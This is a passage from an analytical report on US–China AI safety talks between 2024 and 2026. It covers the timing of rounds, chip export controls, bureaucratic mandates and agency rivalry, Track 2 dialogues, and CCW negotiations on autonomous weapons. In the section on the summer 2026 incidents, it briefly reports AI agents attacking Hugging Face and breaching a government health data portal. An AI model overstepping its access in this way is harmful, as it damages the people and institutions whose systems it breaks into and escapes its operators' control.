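No readout or press report of a meeting on 27 November seems to have appeared by 4 December. A secret meeting is possible but unlikely, since both governments had publicized the talks in September. The round may have been postponed, or the governments may have decided that the Shenzhen meeting had made it unnecessary.

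Whether the dialogue has stalled depends on whose version of the promise one uses. If no round took place, the dialogue missed the step Beijing announced. Washington can say that the presidents' conversation on 19 November was the "exchange" in its fact sheet. UDN reports that the two sides agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December. On the plainest reading, the two governments promised a round of talks in November, and there is no public sign of one. I would call that a probable stall, though a short one so far.

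The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Officials would still have to work out the thresholds and staffing, so a meeting between the presidents would not by itself make up for a missed round of lower-level talks.

### Elections

One plausible reason for the silence after Geneva is that China was waiting for the result of the American election of 5 November 2024. However, the presidents made their pledge on nuclear weapons eleven days after the vote, when Biden had about two months left in office. An outgoing president could make this pledge as easily as a new one because it required no vote in Congress and no change to either side's plans.

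An election can't explain why nothing happened for more than a year after Trump took office. A new administration needs time to appoint people and review policy, but the tariff war is a more likely explanation for most of 2025. Neither explains the months from the Busan truce to May 2026.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 didn't stop the talks either, since Trump and Xi agreed to the channel less than six weeks before them, but the elections may have affected what came next. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but announced some on 20 November. In between, voters from both parties showed that they opposed unlimited growth in data centers, and technology outages led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. In two-level game terms, having no agreement may have become more politically damaging at home. The outages could also have changed Trump's mind without any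 pressure from voters, so a shock explains the timing as well as domestic approval does.

VOA reports that Trump, speaking at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it". Read literally, "anything to control" would rule out the joint guardrails he announced within days. A more charitable reading is that he objects to rules made by many governments but not to a bargain between two. On that reading, he could accept a bilateral incident channel and still refuse a UN rule with the same content.

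Domestic politics can also widen what an American negotiator can offer, because some of the pressure in Washington is for stricter rules. In the same week, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

The incident channel is the most specific case for domestic approval as a cause of delay. If Triolo is right that the channel needs reporting rules for companies, each government has to impose those rules at home before it can carry out the agreement. This would explain why two presidents could announce a channel in September that still had no public procedure in November. But eight weeks is a short time to set up such a system, and a delay that short would fit any explanation.

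### Chip controls and the trade truce

New American chip restrictions have not ended the AI talks, which suggests that China does not refuse to discuss AI safety until it gets better chips. The United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, and a month later Xi agreed at Woodside to hold AI talks. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and spoke in favor of cooperation on AI risks. The September talks on AI did not cover export controls, according to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative.

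A weaker form of linkage is harder to exclude. Beijing could let the presidents' summit go ahead but delay a meeting of officials, which would have far less serious consequences than canceling the summit. If a round was planned for 27 November, the new rule came eleven days before it. On 4 December Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. In his reported remarks, he didn't tie the AI dialogue to the restrictions. A government withholding talks to get a concession would normally want the other side to know it, so his silence is some evidence against linkage.

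The rule's timing probably had little to do with the dialogue, which makes cause and effect a little easier to judge. Gulf News presents the rule as a response to allegations involving Nvidia, whose chief executive told Congress in December that he believed people were smuggling computers with its chips into China.

Chips may also give Washington less leverage than they did. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip Chinese companies can buy under license, but Bessent said they had ordered few of them while China built up its own suppliers, though he had an interest in saying so. If he is right, easier licenses for the H200 would win little in return, and China would want something better, presumably newer chips. Trump ruled those out on 20 November, when he said he would sell only "older chips" and would be content to sell none.

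The trade truce affects the dialogue more directly, because the AI talks now take place under the trade mechanism. UDN, citing the *Financial Times*, reported before the Washington summit that the United States had offered to extend the truce by six months and that China wanted it to last until the end of Trump's term. The two governments settled on two months. BigGo Finance reported that in Shenzhen they agreed to extend it past its new expiry in January.

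Sharing a mechanism with the trade talks gives the AI talks a calendar and senior officials who attend. Without these, the first AI round of 2026 might have come later. But a quarrel over tariffs could now delay a meeting about AI accidents. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, advised the governments in May to handle chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere. They have kept the subjects apart on the agenda, but the same two men lead both negotiations.

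### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The presidents agreed to start the dialogue two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused it. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from public release, for fear that hackers would exploit it, may have helped bring about the agreement. Bessent's "protocol" was meant to keep such models away from non-state groups.

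The subject changed over the summer. In May, Bessent talked mainly about who might get hold of a model, but in September he proposed that governments notify each other of incidents. The agents' attack on Hugging Face came between the two statements, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. This sequence supports a shock as the explanation better than any of the other dates do. Domestic approval doesn't obviously predict a change of subject, and China's demands on chips were unrelated to this one.

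The evidence that the incidents influenced the talks is still thin. An alert system is a standard proposal for rivals who worry about accidents, and American officials may already have been preparing one. The incidents also don't seem to have sped up the talks. The September meeting came just before a state visit, when trade negotiators from both countries would have met anyway.

Both incidents VOA describes involved American systems, so if the channel had existed that summer, Washington would have been warning Beijing. That may have made the idea more attractive to China. It also means the United States proposed a system under which, judging by these incidents, it would have more to disclose than China.

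### Who thinks they are ahead

Statements from both countries support the theory of shifting power more strongly than the timing of the talks supports an explanation based on any single event. Bessent said in May that the United States could have constructive talks about AI because it was in the lead, and that he doubted the same talks would happen if China were far ahead. Trump wants to keep the lead and share little, and a leader who expects to stay ahead is in no hurry to accept limits.

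Wu Xinbo of Fudan University warned in September that Washington might be using the offer of AI talks to slow China down, and that China "must be very careful". He said this at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, according to UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*. A country that believes it is catching up has good reason to be wary of a freeze on AI development. Wu also thought the two countries should consider writing rules together, since he put their combined share of the world's AI capability at 90 percent, but he saw no sign that the United States itself meant to slow down.

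Wu is a scholar, not an official, and Trump's boasts about the American lead were partly for voters. Still, these motives don't depend on a hostile agency or an approaching election, and they would persist if Washington relaxed its chip rules. They explain the lack of limits on development much better than they explain the lack of a telephone procedure, because a country can send a short warning about an accident without giving up its lead.

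### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation on AI difficult. He still sees some use in talks that help each government understand the risks.

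The results from Shenzhen support his view so far, since they added only an unwritten pledge and some guardrails without content. But the two governments have been able to agree on more in other areas. At the Washington summit they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, and they put the Board of Trade into operation that week. If there is a limit to what they can agree on, it is lower for AI than for trade or military matters, and McGuire's point about the race may explain why.

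Supporters of a narrow agenda share this pessimism. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". He suggested that each government explain what worries it about advanced AI and what it can do within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. A narrow agenda would need few people's consent at home and almost no verification, and it would leave the chip dispute to other meetings.

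The weakness of a narrow agenda is that almost any meeting would count as a success. Officials could exchange views about risk every autumn and never decide which incidents to report. The agenda would be easier to judge if it included one small task that the governments could visibly complete or fail, such as agreeing on a form for the first notice of an incident and sending a test message. They could practice on the Hugging Face attack, much of which is already public, so neither government would have to reveal a secret.

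## Documents and testimony: negotiators' authority and rival agencies

Every delegation works under a mandate, which sets the topics it may discuss and the commitments it may make without asking its capital. Two delegations could probably draft a form for reporting AI incidents in an afternoon, but if their mandates cover only an exchange of views, they have no authority to adopt it, however well they get on.

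### How a delegation gets its mandate

The department in charge usually drafts the instructions and sends them to every other department with an interest. Officials there can approve the draft, ask for changes or object, a step diplomats call clearance. If two departments disagree, either their superiors settle the dispute or the drafters soften the text until nobody objects. A delegate who receives an offer that the instructions don't cover can accept it *ad referendum*, meaning subject to approval at home, or just promise to report it.

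Suppose an American delegation is instructed to propose "prompt" warnings of serious AI incidents, and the Chinese delegation suggests a 24-hour deadline. The Americans may like the idea, but the agencies that investigate hacking would have to meet the deadline. One of them may want 72 hours so that a warning doesn't reveal how it found the intruder. The delegation has to go home and ask before it can answer, which looks to an outsider the same as not wanting a deadline.

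For binding agreements, the State Department has a written version of this process, the Circular 175 procedure, which takes its name from a departmental circular of 1955. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual sets out roughly these steps:

1. An office asks the secretary of state, or an official acting for the secretary, for authority to negotiate an agreement, to sign it, or both.
2. The department's lawyers add a memorandum on the legal basis for the agreement, including any legislation it would need.
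3. Other offices and departments with an interest clear the request.
4. Negotiators who want to take a firm position outside their authority must get approval first.
5. The department reports the finished agreement to Congress.

Departments other than State can negotiate, but by law they must consult the secretary of state before concluding an international agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent can therefore lead the AI talks, but he would still have to consult Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, before concluding a binding agreement.

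The US–China AI talks have so far produced nothing more binding than political promises, which don't need Circular 175 authority. The two governments could set up their incident channel as a political promise too. That would be quicker, but nobody would have to write the memorandum on how the government will carry out the agreement. The lack of that requirement may be one reason the presidents could announce a channel before anyone had said who would staff it.

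The nearest Chinese equivalent is a 1990 law on the procedure for concluding treaties. For an agreement between governments, the foreign ministry, or another ministry in consultation with it, sends a recommendation and a Chinese draft to the State Council, China's cabinet. If the negotiators later need major changes, they must send the draft back. A ministry can decide on agreements in its own field, but it must refer important ones to the State Council, along with any that touch another ministry's duties. An agreement on AI incidents would touch the duties of several ministries. The law covers only the state's part of the process, and Communist Party commissions set much of the policy that the ministries carry out.

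These rules determine whose approval a negotiator needs. Neither government has published its instructions for the talks in Geneva or New York, so researchers must infer the negotiators' mandates from who attended and what they announced.

### Why departments disagree

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and wants something slightly different. A president can't read every export license, so a department can interpret his policy its own way for some time before he notices. A delegation abroad is also an agent, and a narrow mandate stops it from giving too much away. But the delegation then has to call home more often and can't follow up a good idea on the spot.

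Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, focuses on how the agents deal with each other. In his bureaucratic politics model, the heads of different organizations bargain over policy, and each person's view depends a good deal on their job. Commerce officials regularly hear from chip companies, for example, while Treasury officials hear from banks worried about hackers. Even with the same information and equally good intentions, they could disagree about China and end up with a policy none of them would have chosen.

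### Geneva: technology officials meet a diplomat

In May 2024, the White House gave its delegation to Geneva the modest task of exchanging views on how the two governments understood and dealt with AI risks. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, led the delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials.

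Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's delegation. According to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), it included people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services, and the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission.

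Yang's job covered the whole relationship with the United States, so chip restrictions were a natural subject for him. Chhabra and Center had come to talk about dangerous models. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

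The official Chinese list doesn't disprove Singer's account of the conversation, because it names agencies and not the people they sent. Although four of the five bodies listed besides the foreign ministry deal with science, industry, planning or the internet, a technical ministry can send its international relations staff, and any engineers who attend may sit silently while the head of the delegation reads out a prepared position.

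Neither delegation had much power to commit its government. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, describes the delegates as mid-level officials and says both countries had low expectations for the talks. The delegates could have recommended a second meeting or a list of topics, but they were very unlikely to agree to restrict either country's AI program.

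Neither list includes a defense ministry. Biden and Xi still made their pledge on nuclear weapons six months later, presumably because each commands the forces that would have to keep it. The absence would matter more for rules that the armed forces would have to help write, such as rules on investigating accidents with autonomous weapons.

The lists also don't show whether anyone came from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department's standards agency had set up a few months earlier to test advanced models. China had no obvious counterpart until February 2025, when Chinese universities and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association.

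### New York: more power, fewer specialists

When official talks resumed in September 2026, much more senior people led them, inside the trade consultations.

| | Geneva, 2024 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | Chhabra (White House) and Center (State) | Bessent (Treasury) |
| Chinese lead | Yang Tao, department head at the foreign ministry | He Lifeng, vice premier |
| Others identified | US Commerce; Chinese science, industry, planning, internet and party bodies | US trade representative Jamieson Greer; Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang |
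| Defense officials identified | None | None |
| Follow-up | None announced | Within the trade consultations |

Bessent and He Lifeng had authority that the Geneva delegations lacked. Bessent proposed a notification system himself, and five days later the presidents announced an incident channel. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*, Li said a working group would continue discussions the next day. He Lifeng can also give orders to the commerce ministry, which Yang could not do.

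Under the new arrangement, the technical agencies no longer have a visible role. Some of their staff may have attended the talks in New York, since neither side seems to have published a full list of participants. But the readout in China Daily has three paragraphs on the trade talks, followed by one sentence on AI. The Chinese commerce ministry said that follow-up work would stay inside the trade mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

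Trade officials can arrange a meeting about AI incidents, but they would need help deciding what counts as an incident. The Treasury has its own interest in the issue, since Bessent has warned that hackers could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. But he doesn't run the agencies that test models or investigate break-ins.

The two sides may also still expect to discuss different things. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list model testing or human control, both of which Bessent expected to discuss. If so, the dialogue would have the same problem as Geneva, though with more senior people.

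Bessent and He had another chance to talk at the Shenzhen summit that November. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported beforehand that they planned to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel on the sidelines. If they did, Washington could count that as the round of talks it had promised for that month, but a conversation between two trade negotiators would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

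### Who has a say on AI

No single agency in either capital could run an incident channel alone. The main responsibilities look roughly like this:

| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry; party foreign affairs office |
| Testing and regulating models | Commerce's standards agency, mainly through voluntary testing | Cyberspace Administration; industry ministry |
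| Export controls | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy | Commerce ministry |
| Hacking | Homeland Security, FBI, National Security Agency | Cyberspace Administration; police and state security ministries |
| Military AI | Defense Department | Central Military Commission |
| The 2026 dialogue | Treasury | He Lifeng and the commerce ministry |

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the State Department would probably want to warn Beijing within hours. The FBI might want silence while it collects evidence, and intelligence officials might object to revealing how they learned of the break-in. The Commerce Department would know the most about testing the model, but the official in charge of the dialogue works at the Treasury. In their public statements, officials haven't said who would settle such a disagreement quickly.

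The military pledge from Shenzhen raises a similar problem. Bessent announced that humans should be involved in major military operations, but the Treasury has no authority over the armed forces. The Pentagon would have to decide whether the pledge adds anything to its existing directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force.

Export controls bring government agencies into open conflict. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved licenses covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Pentagon has identified some of those companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Commerce replied that it applies strict conditions, and an approval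 doesn't mean that the chips were delivered.

### The quarrel over chips

The rivalry became public in November 2026. Officials had disagreed for months about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. On 13 November, Bessent said on CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export blacklist, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, Axios).

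Commerce has less formal power than the veto Bessent's phrase suggests. Under the export regulations, a committee chaired by Commerce decides by majority vote whether to add a company to the list. Its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. With State and Defense in favor, one or two more votes should have been enough. Commerce's main advantage was presumably that it could put off a vote as chair, and none of the news reports mentions a vote taking place.

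Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* relays a claim from Axios's unnamed sources that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room, and that Lutnick promised to look into it. A Commerce spokeswoman said the conversation never took place. Bessent also had reasons to blame Lutnick, since both men had wanted the Treasury job and a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had people looking for someone to blame.

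Lutnick was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. His account should be more useful than anonymous quotations, though he has at least as much to defend as Bessent.

Three days after Bessent's interview, Commerce issued a broader rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bloomberg's report, carried in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, says the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so responsibility for drafting had evidently shifted away from Commerce.

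Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, was pushing for tighter chip controls, with support from Rubio and Greer, while Lutnick resisted them. The dispute was therefore not simply between officials who want to cooperate with China and officials who don't. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent considers it a priority to reduce AI risks with Beijing, but not at the expense of limits on chips. The dispute shows that departments can hold up export policy, but these reports contain no evidence that Lutnick held up the safety talks.

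Beijing could find it harder to tell what American negotiators have the authority to discuss. US officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation. Yet after Trump and Xi's truce of October 2025, Bessent confirmed that Washington would suspend one such control for a year in return for a Chinese concession on rare earths, as ANP's *VS schorten handelsbeperking die Nexperia raakte een jaar op* reports. This gives Chinese negotiators good reason to keep asking about chips, even when their American counterparts say they can't discuss them.

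### Rival ministries in Beijing

Less is publicly known about disputes between agencies in Beijing, where cabinet ministers don't criticize each other on television. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) found much bargaining behind the formal hierarchy. Ministries and provinces of the same rank couldn't give each other orders, so a large project like the Three Gorges Dam needed years of negotiation, and disputes went up the ranks to someone with authority over everyone involved. Scholars later called this system "fragmented authoritarianism".

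China's rules for generative AI fit this pattern. The Cyberspace Administration's April 2023 draft would have made companies responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, published in July, only required companies to take steps to improve accuracy, and it no longer covered systems that they didn't offer to the public. Seven agencies issued the final version, including the planning agency and the science and industry ministries, which have more interest in helping the industry grow. Public comments and worries about the economy may also have softened the rules, so the involvement of the other agencies doesn't prove that they forced the changes.

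He Lifeng's rank helps with only some of these ministries. The Cyberspace Administration answers to a party commission under Xi, and the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. He Lifeng would need their cooperation or an order from Xi for an incident channel that covered hacking or military systems.

Lieberthal and Oksenberg did their research in the 1980s, and Xi has since concentrated far more power in party commissions. He can probably settle disputes between ministries faster than earlier leaders could. But more questions may also have to wait for him, and an official who isn't sure what Xi wants is safest repeating the approved position. No public evidence shows a Chinese ministry blocking an AI agreement that Xi wanted, so for China, agency rivalry remains a plausible but unverified explanation of delay.

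### What participants and observers remember

In the Brookings discussion, Ryan Hass blamed the failure of the Geneva round on poor diplomatic preparation. He proposed that officials agree on the agenda and on what they expect to achieve before they meet. Singer also thinks that the two sides came to discuss different things. His agreement makes the claim more credible, but neither man was there and both may have heard it from the same Americans.

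The RSIS commentary, published a week after the meeting, treats the fact that the two sides met at all as a good sign and doesn't describe a failure. Hass and Singer were speaking two years later, knowing that no second round had followed, and it is easy in hindsight to find the mistake that doomed a first meeting. Singer was also urging Trump and Xi to start a new dialogue, so it helped his argument if the first one had failed for a reason they could fix. Hass takes part in unofficial talks, which look more valuable when the official ones go badly.

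The Chinese readout supports them on one point. Yang's delegation called for "people-centered" AI, wanted the United Nations to take the lead and objected to American restrictions, all established Chinese positions. Officials without authority to depart from a text tend to read it out. But governments also write readouts for the public, so we can't tell how much of the day the delegation spent restating these positions.

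American participants in a Track 2 group that met in Thailand in 2024 had a similar experience with their Chinese counterparts. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese preferred to begin with broad principles, and that the Americans persuaded them to work through practical cases. This account flatters the Americans, and a Chinese participant might describe the talks differently.

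### What Track 2 can do

Unofficial groups have more time than officials. Edelman, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said that officials can't spend a hundred hours on a discussion or write a fifty-page study of each question. The Thailand group did some of this slower work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, recalled that the American term "system" could be translated as "platform" in Chinese, and that the two sides understood their differences only after both wrote down their definitions.

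People in unofficial talks can also say things that would be hard to repeat officially. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former official thought he might have been joking. In a formal meeting, a remark like that could have led to a diplomatic protest, but the group carried on. It discussed accident investigations partly because neither country was likely to let the other lead an inquiry into its military.

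The same former official assumed that someone at every meeting was there to gather intelligence. He didn't mind, because he wanted the information to reach Beijing, and an intelligence report would get it there faster. This way of communicating is unusual, but it doesn't require clearance from any American department.

Track 2 talks can also include companies, which intergovernmental talks usually leave out. The *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, well before the US and Chinese governments held their own talks there. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They could agree to that in a few days because none of them had to enforce it, and no official US–China text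 has adopted the rule.

All these groups can prepare an agreement, but they can't make a government want it. After seven years of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and similar efforts, officials in both countries have had plenty of unofficial advice about definitions and accidents. If they still lack a threshold for reporting AI incidents, a shortage of ideas is probably not the reason.

### Can't the leaders just overrule them?

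Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that Allison's model excuses presidents too easily. A president decides whom to listen to, chooses the heads of departments and can overrule them when he cares about the result. On this view, if talks fail because departments disagree, the president has allowed the talks to fail.

The chip dispute largely supports Krasner. According to the Axios sources, White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce about Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025 without success. But Trump said in November that he had seen a reason to wait, because acting could have caused "a blow-up with China" (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*). If so, Lutnick wasn't defying the president by delaying. When the scandal made delay too damaging, the administration issued a major rule within days of Bessent's complaint, though officials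 must have started work on it earlier.

Trump could also overrule the other camp. Later that month he helped Nvidia's former chief executive return to his job, which surprised officials who favored a harder line on China, according to Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report. Both camps won something that month, and each time Trump's support seems to have mattered more than which department was formally responsible.

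Sometimes the departments may not know what the president wants. Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. Yet Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. His advisers said his position on chips varied from day to day, according to a November 2026 report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. An agency can hardly follow instructions that keep changing, and it can easily choose the version it prefers.

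The same thing happened over Taiwan. Trump called a pending arms sale a "very good negotiating chip" with China, and Rubio then told lawmakers that such sales weren't negotiable (*Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times). This gives Beijing good reason to wait for the president instead of bargaining with his officials. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said in November that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). That would help explain why nearly all the agreements on AI have come from summits.

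Krasner's objection is therefore strongest for the biggest questions. If Trump and Xi both wanted to limit AI development, Lutnick or a Chinese ministry probably could not stop them for long. Agencies better explain delays on small matters, where a leader may not bother to overrule them. It took a scandal and a fall in technology shares to get Trump to deal with chip access, and a form for reporting AI incidents is unlikely to get that much attention.

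A leader's order does less for an incident channel than for an export rule. Companies have to follow a rule once the Commerce Department publishes it, but a channel still depends on agencies that would rather withhold information. The presidents could test how much of the delay is due to their agencies by each naming one office to run the channel and setting a date for the first test message. Until they give that order, the presidents are mostly responsible for the delay. If they gave it and the date passed without a message, the agencies would have to explain why.

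## Comparison of multilateral forums

Two presidents can order their agencies to set up an incident channel, but no one has authority over all the delegations in a forum with dozens of members. The forum's rules therefore determine how much one reluctant government can delay. The table below compares six forums.

| Forum | Start | Members | Rule | Highest output | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
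| Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva | 2014 | 128 parties | Consensus | Agreed "elements of an instrument", not binding | Nov 2026: two more years to develop an instrument |
| REAIM summits on military AI | 2023 | Invited states; 85 attended in 2026 | Each state decides whether to endorse | Blueprint for Action, 61 endorsements | Feb 2026: 35 endorsements, without the US or China |
| AI summits | 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first, about three times as many by 2026 | Each state decides whether to sign | Joint declarations | Feb 2026: voluntary declaration in New Delhi |
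| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | All 193 UN members | No decisions on substance | Summary by the co-chairs | July 2026: first session |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries | Binds only those that ratify | Treaty | Open for signature since Sept 2024 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | 7 countries and the EU | Consensus | Voluntary code of conduct for companies | 2025: companies begin reporting on the code |

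### How the consensus rule works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or affect soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal expert group.

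Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects to a text and, if nobody does, adopts it without a vote. Any of the 128 parties can block it, so a deal will probably contain only what the least willing party will accept, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains.

Suppose a rule can have any strength from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a full ban), and each state accepts anything up to its own maximum. The maximum is 80 for 100 states, 50 for 27 states, and 20 for one state. Consensus can't produce a rule stronger than 20. If the state with the lowest maximum dropped its objection, the limit would rise only to 50, because the 27 states would block anything stronger.

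In a forum of 128 states, a two-thirds vote requires 86, so 100 states could adopt a strong rule over the objections of the other 28. Those 28 would refuse to join, so the choice is between a weak rule for all 128 states and a strong one for only 100. If the 28 make most of the weapons, the strong rule might restrain fewer weapons than the weak one.

A consensus rule doesn't always prevent new law. In 1995 the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army depended on them. In 2003 it adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, although clearing up after a war is less contentious than giving up a weapon. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a *Guardian* report, overlooks the 2003 protocol when it blames the high threshold for the CCW's failure to adopt any new law on weapons in 30 years.

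### Three years on one draft

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The group's report was due at the end of 2026, though the parties hoped to receive it before the end of 2025.

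The group worked from a single draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. One version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It would ban those that can't be used lawfully and regulate the rest. Commanders would have to limit the kinds of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission without a human, and someone would have to be able to switch it off in time. Each state would need a way to investigate incidents that might have broken the laws of war.

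The bans are weaker than they sound, because using a weapon unlawfully is already unlawful. The limits on commanders add more. A paragraph against states making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully also added more, because most of the draft covered only how armies use weapons.

The day before the group's last session was due to end, in den Bosch explained why he had cut that paragraph, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but changing it to "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Since neither verb was acceptable, he left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the cut, but none of them threatened to block the report over it.

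According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Later cuts removed any mention of ethics, the design and development of the weapons, and whether their behavior is predictable and explainable. The final version also refers only to the laws of war, while the draft had covered all international law.

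The states that wanted less lost on at least one point, the definition of the weapons. Some had proposed defining them by their purpose or main function, which would have let a government exempt a drone by saying it was designed for something else. According to a UN transcript of the last day, the chair put on record that the group had considered this and chosen to define the weapons by what they can do.

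At the same session, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. A week later, Austria said the report should be the basis for negotiating one. Both governments could accept the report because it did not specify its purpose.

The session overran, so the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting continue past midnight without officially missing its deadline. The group adopted the report its mandate required, officially on 4 September 2026, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

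### What the Review Conference decided

The parties then had to decide at their Review Conference, which they hold every five years, what to do with the report. Their positions were already clear at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted to negotiate. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if the parties only repeated the old mandate, because it doubted that more of the same would be worth the cost.

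The American delegation asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions and smaller groups for legal and technical questions. A government would ask for this whether it wanted to get the details right or to postpone a treaty.

In November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The talks ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The expert group can recommend whether the instrument should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The conference president said the parties agreed on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries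 agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). English-language reports give the verb as "elaborate".

The word "elaborate" wasn't new either. The 2021 Review Conference had told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In five years, the parties had moved from "possible measures" to "an instrument", which is a small step but goes further than the discussion forum Russia had asked for in September.

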